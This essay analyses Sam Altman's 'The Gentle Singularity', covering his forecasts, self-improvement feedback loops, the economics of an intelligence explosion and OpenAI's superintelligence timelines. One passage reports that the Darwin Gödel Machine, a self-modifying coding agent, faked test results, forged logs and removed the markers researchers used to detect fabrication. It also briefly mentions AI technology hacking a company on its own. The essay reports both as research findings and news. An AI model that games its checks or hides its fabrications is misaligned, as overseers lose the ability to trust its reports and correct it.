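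Most of the essay describes mid-2025 or forecasts the next ten years. Altman also stated some preferences, but he made no commitments. The closest he came was calling OpenAI primarily "a superintelligence research company." In January he had written only that the company was beginning to aim for superintelligence.

| Claim | Kind of statement | How Altman qualified it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
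| The takeoff has started | Description | Not at all | Depends on what counts as the start |
| Superintelligence is close | Forecast | Not at all | Open, and "close" has no date |
| Agents that do real cognitive work arrived in 2025 | Description | Not at all | True |
| Scientists are two or three times more productive | Description | "We already hear from scientists" | Rests on what scientists say about themselves |
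| Systems that find novel insights will arrive in 2026 | Forecast | "Will likely" | True in mathematics |
| Robots that do tasks in the real world will arrive in 2027 | Forecast | "May" | Open |
| Intelligence and energy will become wildly abundant in the 2030s | Forecast | Not at all | Open |
| Living through all this will feel manageable | Forecast | "Probably" | Open |
| Superintelligence should be cheap and widely held, once alignment is solved | Preference | "Might be something like" | Events can't refute it |

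In "The Gentle Singularity," Altman worded his predictions more cautiously for each year from 2025 to 2027, as a forecaster should. He then made predictions about the 2030s without that caution, although he had the least evidence for them.

### The borrowed physics

An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing inside can escape, not even light. The singularity lies within it, where density is infinite according to general relativity. A traveller crossing the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing unusual but could no longer avoid the singularity. The comparison suits "The Gentle Singularity", which describes a takeoff that began while people were going about their lives.

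Taken strictly, "past the event horizon" also means that nobody can stop the takeoff any more. McKay's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring* drew that conclusion, and called the idea that people could still stop or significantly slow the process a "comfortable illusion". Kahn's *Past the event horizon?* (2025) took the phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which is a much weaker claim because people can halt a process that has begun. Altman did not say which he meant, and he gave no argument that the takeoff was irreversible. When he and Brockman asked for limits on superintelligence in November 2026, they must have assumed that it was reversible.

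"Singularity" also has a strict meaning in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains it for fluids as speeds that grow without bound within a finite time. Exponential growth never does this, because a quantity that doubles every year is finite on every date. But if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Altman wrote of "the long arc of exponential technological progress", so the growth he described has no singularity in this sense.

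Writers on AI usually use "singularity" more loosely. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) defines it as a hypothetical stage at which AI speeds up progress so much that nobody can reliably predict or control it. Altman accepted the part about prediction, since he found it hard even to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035. The part about control is hard to reconcile with his description of a future that feels "impressive but manageable".

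Altman went further in July 2026, saying on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Riemer and Peter, who think he is wrong, quote the remark in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) pointed out that he spoke only days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own. In the black hole comparison, being in the singularity is a step beyond being past the event horizon. But Altman also thought there had been no single tipping point, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, so it is unclear what had to happen between June 2025 and July 2026 to make the stronger statement true.

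### Which loops are already running?

Altman attributed the acceleration he expected to several feedback loops.

Altman said two of these loops were already running. In the research loop, AI tools help people find scientific insights and build better AI, which then helps them more. In the economic loop, AI creates value, which pays for more data centres, which run more AI. The computing deals OpenAI made in 2025 fit this description, but they were so much larger than its revenue that investors must have been paying partly for value they expected AI to create later.

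The loops involving machinery had not yet begun, but Altman thought that robots that build other robots, and "in some sense" data centres that build other data centres, were not far off. He imagined people making the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, after which those robots would dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. He did not estimate how long a million robots would need to build the next million, although the speed of this loop depends on it. If the number of robots doubled every year, a million would become about a billion in ten years, but if it doubled every five years, that would take fifty.

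Altman called the research loop "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said it was not the same as an AI system updating its own code completely autonomously. In this loop, people still choose the questions, judge the results and decide what to build, and those steps limit the speed. To make a researcher three times as productive, AI has to cut the time each result takes by two thirds. Altman also imagined doing a decade's worth of research in a year, which would require cutting the time by 90%, or in a month, which would require cutting it by more than 99%. So a laboratory could hand most of its work to AI and still be far from those speeds, because the remaining work, including waiting for experiments to finish, would take up nearly all the time.

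As evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research, Altman wrote that scientists said they were two or three times more productive than before AI. He cited no study and did not say which scientists he meant or how they measured their productivity. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. A scientist who gets a program in ten minutes instead of two hours will remember the time saved, but may forget the afternoon spent fixing the program's mistakes. A proper test would compare how much finished research similar scientists produce with and without the tools.

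*The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, by thezvi, relays a quicker check from the economist Robin Hanson, who asked whether scientists' wages shouldn't be two or three times higher if they produce two or three times as much. thezvi put the question to OpenAI's o3-pro and got the reply that contracts and pay scales adjust slowly, employers keep part of the gain, and a rise of perhaps 10% was more likely at first. That is a fair answer, so flat wages in 2025 neither refute nor support the productivity claim.

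Kahn thought new research on self-improving systems suggested that Altman might be right. He described the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and Google DeepMind had built with the Japanese company Sakana AI. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own program:

1. The agent takes a test of programming ability.
2. It reads the logs of its attempt and proposes one change to its own code.
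3. It makes the change, and the new version takes the test.
4. Every version that still works goes into an archive, even if it scored worse than its parent, and the agent can start its next change from any of them.

Keeping the weaker versions prevents the search from getting stuck on a line of changes that doesn't lead to improvement. After 80 generations, the score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a common coding benchmark, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another benchmark, Polyglot, where the best human-written agent scored 16%.

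This is closer to a system updating its own code than Altman's larval loop is, but the agent improved the program around a language model, not the model itself. The changes still helped when the researchers swapped in a different model. A better program can improve the results from a given model, but further progress eventually needs a better model, and the experiment did not show that the agent could produce one.

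The agent also sometimes cheated by reporting tests it had never run and forging the logs. When the researchers rewarded it for reducing such fabrications, it often did so, but in some cases it removed the markers they used to detect fabrications. They noticed because they logged every change in a record that the agent couldn't alter. Kahn concluded that it remained to be seen whether the singularity would be gentle.

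### Why would it be gentle?

Altman rested his case for gentleness mainly on human nature. People are "capable of adapting to almost anything", he wrote, and wonders soon become routine. Someone amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph is soon wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. In the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expected the world to become rich enough to consider policies that it could not afford before, and people to find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. (He argued from the shape of the curve as well, which is a separate question.)

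Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summarized the essay's thesis as "AI is all upside". That is unfair, because Altman expects job losses and some things to "go really wrong". thezvi took the argument more seriously and went through it line by line.

He objected that families, games and lakes set a very low standard, because people plausibly enjoyed all of them 100,000 years ago. The forecast that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in these ways amounts to little more than saying that people will be alive. He also thought that people can't adapt to something that kills them or takes the resources they live on, and that they can't adapt enough to compete with something far more capable than they are.

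On jobs, Altman wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think modern office work was a game. He hoped that future jobs would look just as fake to people today and feel just as important to those doing them. thezvi replied that earlier inventions were tools, which left people as the most capable agents, but that if AI does everything better, it will do the new jobs too. He cited chess, where teams of humans and computers could beat computers playing alone until the humans no longer added anything.

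Altman partly answered this by writing that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care very much about machines. thezvi accepted that some work counts only if a human does it, and that nobody would pay to watch two computers play for a human title. But this falls far short of showing that billions of people would have jobs, and Altman did not name the policies that would support the rest. The journalist Matt Yglesias wished that he had. thezvi understood why Altman kept quiet, since anyone who names a painful trade-off early gets attacked for it. He worried more that once superintelligence does the work, nothing would force the people who control it to honour a social contract, even if many of them might choose to be generous.

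thezvi also doubted that people had adapted to AI even in 2025. In his view they had mostly found ways to ignore it, and had little idea what the existing systems could do. Altman later said something similar. In an interview from August 2026, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) summarised, he admitted that he had underestimated economic and human inertia. When GPT-4 appeared, he had expected AI to reshape the software industry quickly. Three years later he was himself still clicking through emails, copying and pasting, and keeping to-do lists, although he had OpenAI's coding agent Codex to use instead.

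This inertia helps explain why life had changed so little, but it weakens the essay's argument. If daily life is calm because people haven't yet taken up the technology, the calm is weak evidence of how well they will cope when they do.

### Solve alignment, then share superintelligence

Near the end of the essay, Altman suggested what "the best path forward" might be. Developers should first solve the alignment problem, so that they can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. Then they should make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Users would have a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society sets. He did not say what should happen if superintelligence is ready before alignment is solved.

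Altman's example of misaligned AI was the social media feed, which serves people's short-term wish to keep scrolling at the expense of what they want in the long run. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster whom thezvi quoted, worried that this example gives the wrong impression, because the companies that run such feeds can make them pursue a goal quite reliably but chose the wrong one. He was more concerned that nobody would be able to make a superintelligence pursue any chosen goal. Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, thought Altman had described the right target but was wildly optimistic about reaching it.

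thezvi thought the plan contradicted itself. An AI system that acts on what people collectively want must sometimes refuse what its user wants. Suppose a user asks for help with an advertising campaign that would make a town's teenagers lonelier. A system aligned with the collective would refuse, and a system that gave its user a lot of freedom would help. Altman's broad bounds are supposed to settle such cases, but he left them for society to discuss, and said only that the conversation should start soon. His order of steps is sensible all the same, since distributing a system widely before anyone can control it would multiply the danger.

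Altman also wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter" was within grasp, but the most demanding work remained expensive. McKay noted that the phrase echoes a promise the nuclear industry made about electricity and did not keep. Altman said an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, close to the 0.3 that the research group Epoch had estimated, according to thezvi.

### Agents in 2025

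Altman was right that agents were doing "real cognitive work" by June 2025, which he could already observe when he wrote "The Gentle Singularity". Fixing software is cognitive work, and the Darwin Gödel Machine was solving half the problems on a coding benchmark that spring. This is an easier standard to meet than the one in *Reflections*, which required a material change in what companies produce.

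### Novel insights in 2026

Most of the evidence for this prediction comes from mathematics, where it built up quickly after a poor start. In October 2025, OpenAI faced a backlash when some of its researchers promoted supposed mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5, and one executive deleted his post, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. In February 2026, an internal model attempted ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. Pachocki first claimed six correct solutions, then thought at least five were likely correct, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. But the mathematicians who set the problems had already solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), so success would show the model's skill but not add new knowledge.

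In May, another unreleased model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It was a general-purpose model, not one built for mathematics. Later in the summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported progress on ten more open problems.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. OpenAI reported that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and found a flow that does. Their solution includes a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, which the official problem allows, but *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) notes that the result did not settle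 the case without one.

OpenAI published a written proof together with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. People still have to check that the Lean statement means what mathematicians intended, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) shows, for example, that the code often places stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the written proof does. The code therefore can't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct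 proofs.

OpenAI posted a much larger batch on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that all three depended on an argument with a sign error and that OpenAI revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, found seven of them relevant, and found that Lean had verified only one.

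About 42% of the main results in the batch had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the others to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some errors, possibly serious. He wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, outsiders can't work out how often the model succeeds.

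Later that month, OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Clay problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists whom OpenAI had convened said on 10 November that they were satisfied with the proof. The physicists published about a million lines of Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they did not claim to fully understand.

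Altman's forecast also covered other companies' systems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians ran the proof's 17 million lines through several Lean checkers the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Expert forecasters had put the chance that another Clay problem would be solved by the end of the year at 10%.

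A correct proof doesn't necessarily offer an insight. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. Some of the ideas were also older than the models. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Quanta Magazine traced the Navier–Stokes proof to the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, but ITHome's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符* reported that experts who studied the proof more closely came to doubt that it follows their route. If those experts are right, more of the proof was new than OpenAI had realised.

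Mathematicians also build on one another's ideas, and everyone would still credit a human author of these proofs with a novel insight. When the essay appeared, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from Faster, Please!, asked whether the essay's timeline was too short. It was not too short for insights in mathematics, but Understanding AI cautions that the ability to produce novel insights may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

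### Robots in 2027

Altman wrote that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world". The Indian Express later reported this as a prediction that such robots would be commonplace by 2027, which is a much stronger claim. Taken literally, Altman's sentence could hardly turn out false, because robots already welded cars and vacuumed floors when he wrote it. He presumably meant machines that can do many different tasks in places nobody has prepared for them, but he did not say how many tasks or how reliably, so there will be no clear way to judge at the end of 2027 whether he was right.

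## Does a smooth curve make a takeoff gentle?

Altman based his case for calm on the shape of progress as well as on human adaptability. Exponential progress, he wrote, "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". He asked readers to imagine how a prediction of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020, and to compare that with what the five years were actually like.

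He is right about the shape. Suppose AI capability stands at 1 today and doubles every 12 months. Over the past five years it rose from about 0.03 to 1, and over the next five it will rise from 1 to 32, so a graph looks nearly flat up to today and steep afterward. Five years from now the graph will look the same, with 32 in place of 1, because moving along an exponential curve has the same effect as rescaling the vertical axis.

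But the graph also looks the same at any growth rate. A world economy that grows by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, and over a couple of centuries its curve looks flat looking back and steep looking ahead. An AI system that doubled in capability every day would produce the same picture in ten days. You therefore can't tell from the shape how much time people have. Suppose a government needs two years to prepare and pass a law. If AI capability follows a smooth curve that doubles every 12 months, the systems will be four times as capable when the law takes effect. If it follows an equally smooth curve that doubles every month, they will be almost 17 million times as capable.

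### Two smooth curves

Progress can also be smooth without being exponential. Both series in this table start with a doubling that takes 12 months. In the first series, every later doubling also takes 12 months. In the second, each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, so the next two take 9.6 and about 7.7 months.

| Months from now | Constant doubling time | Doubling time shrinks by 20% |
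|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 36 | 8 | 17 |
| 48 | 16 | 148 |
| 54 | 23 | about 1,280 |
| 59 | 30 | about 334,000 |
| 60 | 32 | no finite value |

The last column comes from one formula, in which capability after *t* months is 60/(60 − *t*) raised to the power 3.1. The curve has no jumps before month 60. The first ten doublings take about 54 months, the next ten take less than six, and infinitely many more would fit into the last three weeks. Real capability can't become infinite, so a shortage of chips or some physical limit would slow the growth first, but AI might be far beyond human ability by then.

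With a constant doubling time, people get 12 months to adapt to each doubling, and coping with one prepares them reasonably well for the next. In the accelerating series, they get less time with each doubling. If the government starts work on its two-year law in month 12, capability rises more than eightfold before the law takes effect. If it starts in month 36, the law takes effect in month 60.

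The two series are hard to tell apart early on. After two years they stand at 4 and 4.9, a difference that a rough measure of AI capability could easily miss. Altman's comparison with 2020 has the same weakness. The accelerating series has longer doubling times when extended backwards, so capability would have risen less than ninefold in the five years before month 0, against 32-fold in the constant series. Five manageable years in the past are therefore no sign that the next five will be manageable. thezvi made the same point, writing that if the takeoff had started, the quiet was the "calm before the storm", or perhaps just "how exponentials work". He added that the world becomes strange when somebody builds superintelligence, and that being close to building it changes little.

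### A decade of research in a year

Altman raised the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, which would be 10 or 120 times the present pace. He wrote only that the rate of progress would then "obviously be quite different".

In one sense, ordinary exponential growth already delivers a decade's progress in a year. If capability doubles every 12 months, each year adds as much as all the earlier years together. But the growth rate stays the same, so Altman must have meant a real speed-up. On the simplifying assumption that ten times as much research brings ten times as much progress, a doubling that used to take 12 months would take about five weeks. At 120 times the pace, it would take three days. A 32-fold rise, which used to take five years, would take six months at the first pace and about two weeks at the second. This probably overstates the speed-up, because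 ideas get harder to find as research goes on, but even a fraction of it would leave institutions very little time.

On a logarithmic scale, constant exponential growth is a straight line, and a tenfold speed-up makes the line ten times steeper. Even if the bend were perfectly smooth, past experience would become a poor guide to the pace of change after it. Altman's appeal to the years since 2020 works only if past experience remains a good guide.

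The second series also fits OpenAI's 2023 forecast better. OpenAI expected the transition to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages", which implies that doubling times get shorter, because an exponential with a constant doubling time has no final stage that goes faster than the rest. Altman did not withdraw that forecast in his 2025 essay. He ended it by hoping that humanity would scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully" through superintelligence, but smooth, exponential progress can still be eventful.

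### When does progress speed itself up?

Which series AI follows depends on whether each improvement in AI's ability to do research yields more than enough to produce the next one. Economists usually study this by imagining a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even though the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. AI systems make AI software more efficient, so the same chips can run more AI research, which makes the software more efficient again.

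Diminishing returns work against this loop. For example, developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and must then look for improvements that are harder to make.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, used a single number, *r*, for the returns to software research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, explains it as the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose that all past research adds up to 100 units of effort and that AI systems now do 100 units a year. Doubling the total to 200 takes a year. Doubling it again takes another 200 units, and the time this needs depends on *r*:

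- If *r* is 1, efficiency has doubled, so the same chips do 200 units a year. The second doubling also takes a year, and growth is exponential.
- If *r* is 2, efficiency has doubled twice, so the chips do 400 units a year. The second doubling takes six months, and progress accelerates.
- If *r* is 0.5, efficiency has risen by only 41%. The second doubling takes 17 months, and progress slows down.

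(This ignores improvements during each period, which would shorten all the times but leave the pattern unchanged.) An *r* above 1 therefore means that the feedback alone would speed up AI progress, even without more chips or researchers. If *r* is below 1, companies can still keep progress going by adding chips and researchers, but it would slow down if they stopped.

### How high are the returns?

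Tadepalli, an economist at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates *r* at 1.07. The efficiency of AI at a fixed level of performance has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The estimate is the ratio of the first rate to the second on a logarithmic scale. Its 95% range is wide, from 0.45 to 2.52. Earlier researchers' central estimates were 0.83 from computer chess, about 1.2 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models.

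The speed of a takeoff depends on how far *r* is above 1. The next table assumes that AI does all the research without duplicating its own work, that the number of chips is fixed, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| *r* | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 28 months | about 3,600 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.07 | 11.5 months | about 8 years |
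| 1.47 | 9.6 months | about 4.5 years |
| 2.52 | 7.9 months | just under 3 years |

The row for 1.47 is the accelerating series from the first table. At 1.07, an intelligence explosion is technically under way, but for years it looks much like ordinary exponential growth. Someone hoping for a gentle takeoff could accept that estimate, but the range around it is too wide to justify either confidence or alarm. At one end of the range, a thousandfold improvement takes less than three years, and at the other it practically never happens.

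Tadepalli also argues that *r* alone is not enough. If only the total amount of research labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Improving only efficiency makes people the bottleneck on the tasks that AI can't do, while improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks, so they do less of each. An explosion requires the returns on both to exceed 1.

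For capability, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate uses data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. If research work divides into short and long tasks as Tadepalli assumes, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs a human. This assumption may not hold for the longest tasks, which are also the hardest to measure. Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth in task length to better software and the rest to more computing power.

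Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations draw on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The growth rate of efficiency matters most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, and the main one relies on the prices of open-weight models, so it may not match the rate inside the leading laboratories.

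### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tentatively concluded that the feedback is not currently strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, tripling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about seven points. To reach the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, each point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Seven points would then make research nearly three times as productive. The next tripling needs roughly that increase to arrive as quickly as the last, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year.

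They then estimated the actual figure from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

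The fourfold figure comes from the engineers' own impressions, and the economists think it is very likely too high. Engineering is also only part of research, since experiments need computing power. Both problems suggest the true average is below 9%.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Nobody has shown that this happened, but Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

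Cunningham and his co-authors ask whether one more point of capability speeds up research enough today, while Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if efficiency and automation kept increasing at their recent rates. Their results are compatible because a feedback loop that is too weak now can still be on course to become strong enough.

Other evidence that the loop is getting stronger comes mostly from the companies themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. Outside forecasters were more cautious in August 2025, before most of the companies' evidence appeared. Experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and superforecasters,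 people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%.

### What could hold the loop back?

Even a strong loop can stall when it runs short of something that better software can't replace, and experiments are the main candidate. A laboratory with a million AI researchers could still have to wait for chips to test their good ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

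Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can make up for limited computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two could replace each other, which would let an explosion continue on fixed chips. When they accounted for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, they found that the two could not replace each other, so fixed chips would hold an explosion back. The second version seems more realistic if researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, and less so if small experiments predict large ones well. The data can't show which of these is true.

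AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the amount one of them needs to a hundredth. The total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI starts to improve the other process.

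*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents that improve an algorithm to robots that pick apples. The agents make the easy improvements first. If the robots can reach only two metres, buying more of them gets the low apples picked sooner, but picking the higher ones takes a taller robot. On this view, a burst of improvements made by AI may be a poor guide to later progress.

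These limits apply when the number of chips is fixed. But better AI brings in money for more chips and data, which can sustain an acceleration even if the software loop is too weak on its own. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower because they include construction and fundraising. An acceleration that depends on them would leave people more time than one that takes place entirely in software.

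### The best case for gentleness

The best defence of Altman's conclusion is therefore that advances in the laboratory take time to reach everyday life, whatever the shape of the curve. Faster, Please! was sympathetic to the "gentle" thesis because important technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity. In June 2025 it reported no sign of a very short timeline in broad economic data, business adoption or markets. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

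Physical limits add to the delay. A better algorithm can spread to every data centre in a day, but somebody has to build the data centres and connect them to power. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition got at least 20 data centre projects cancelled in America. Robots are even slower to arrive in large numbers.

An acceleration might also stay narrow, with AI systems improving quickly at programming and mathematics but much more slowly at running a hospital or settling a dispute. If so, most people would have years to learn new work and change their habits, and it would be much easier to share Altman's confidence that people can adapt.

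This is a good argument about jobs and daily life, but slow adoption does little to slow the development of systems inside a laboratory. Researchers still have to keep a powerful system under control even if most firms haven't bought it yet. If the strongest systems stay inside the company, the public also learns less about them, which weakens OpenAI's case that gradual releases let society adapt.

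Fast progress inside laboratories can also turn small leads into large ones, a danger Cunningham and colleagues raise for both companies and countries. If two companies follow the same curve three months apart and capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is always about 19% ahead. In the accelerating series, the same three-month lead makes the leader more than eight times as capable as its rival by month 57. A government used to the smaller gap would have little warning of the larger one.

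Governments and developers could make a takeoff gentler by deciding to slow it. Cunningham and colleagues think that political and social barriers could stop an acceleration even if it were technically possible. Altman did not rely on this in his essay.

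## Did OpenAI's leaders come to expect superintelligence sooner and a faster takeoff?

Someone can expect superintelligence sooner without expecting a faster takeoff. Since 2023, OpenAI's leaders have repeatedly predicted when superintelligence will arrive. They have said much less about how long the takeoff will last, so any change in that forecast is harder to measure.

### Did the dates move closer?

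| Statement | What would exist | How firmly | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, *Governance of superintelligence* | AI that exceeds experts in most domains and does as much work as one of the largest corporations | "Conceivable" within ten years | By May 2033 |
| July 2023, launch of the Superalignment team | Superintelligence | Could arrive this decade | By about 2030 |
| September 2024, *The Intelligence Age* | Superintelligence | "Possible" in "a few thousand days" | March 2030 (2,000 days) to June 2038 (5,000 days) |
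| October 2025, company goal | Automated research intern | Goal | September 2026 |
| October 2025, company goal | Automated AI researcher | Goal | March 2028 |
| December 2025, *Ten years* | Superintelligence | "Almost certain" in ten years | By December 2035 |
| February 2026, India AI Impact Summit | Early superintelligence | Possible within a couple of years | About 2028 |
| February 2026, Express Adda interview | AGI and superintelligence | "Pretty close" and "not that far off" | None given |

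These statements describe different systems. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) defines superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", but its sentence that gives a date sets a lower standard. A company could match the output of a large corporation by running many copies of a system only slightly better than human experts. Such a system might be no more than AGI by OpenAI's 2023 definition.

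An automated AI researcher could fall further short, since it might be excellent at machine learning and poor at medicine or law. OpenAI's date for it is also a goal, so outsiders can't infer from it how likely OpenAI thinks success is. Altman's "early" superintelligence in 2026 has no definition.

The statements also differ in certainty. In the first, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called superintelligence by 2033 only conceivable. In OpenAI's anniversary post of December 2025, Altman gave a later date, 2035, but wrote, "In ten more years, I believe we are almost certain to build superintelligence."

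If "conceivable" means a 20% chance, "almost certain" means 95%, and the yearly chance is constant within each forecast, the 2023 statement implies a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2054, and the 2025 statement implies the same chance by spring 2028. Nobody at OpenAI gave these percentages, and other choices would change both dates. But for almost any reasonable choice, the 2025 statement implies a much earlier date.

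*The Intelligence Age* falls between the two. After the "few thousand days", Altman added, "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there". He expressed confidence that superintelligence would arrive, but not by a particular date. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, called the phrase "pretty open-ended" and took it to mean five and a half to almost fourteen years.

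The earliest dates OpenAI's leaders gave for superintelligence changed less than their confidence did. In July 2023, OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive by about 2030. In February 2026, that date was about four years away, but Altman said superintelligence could be a couple of years away. The earliest date he took seriously had therefore shifted about two years earlier, though part of that shift may come from the word "early".

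The December and February statements don't conflict, because in December Altman gave a date by which he was nearly sure superintelligence would be built, and in February he gave the earliest date he thought possible. In *Ten years*, "we" usually means OpenAI, so he also seems to have been nearly certain that his own company would build it, not just that somebody would.

OpenAI says it met its September 2026 goal for the research intern. Meeting the goal on schedule would be evidence that OpenAI's expectations in autumn 2025 were about right, not that progress was faster than it expected.

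### What Altman said about speed

In January 2023, Altman had told an audience that the world was probably heading for a short timeline and a slow takeoff. He still leaned towards gradual change in *The Intelligence Age*, where he wrote that triumphs such as fixing the climate and founding a space colony would happen "incrementally". He also expected most jobs to change more slowly than people think.

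Altman sounded less sure four months later, when he and several colleagues answered questions on Reddit on 31 January 2025 (a date inferred from a post by the blogger manton, 2025). Asked about recursive self-improvement, he replied that "a fast takeoff is more plausible than i thought a couple of years ago". He added that it was "probably time to write something about this", according to the blog of the headset maker VIVE. Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s Reddit AMA* called the takeoff remark a notable shift from his more measured stance.

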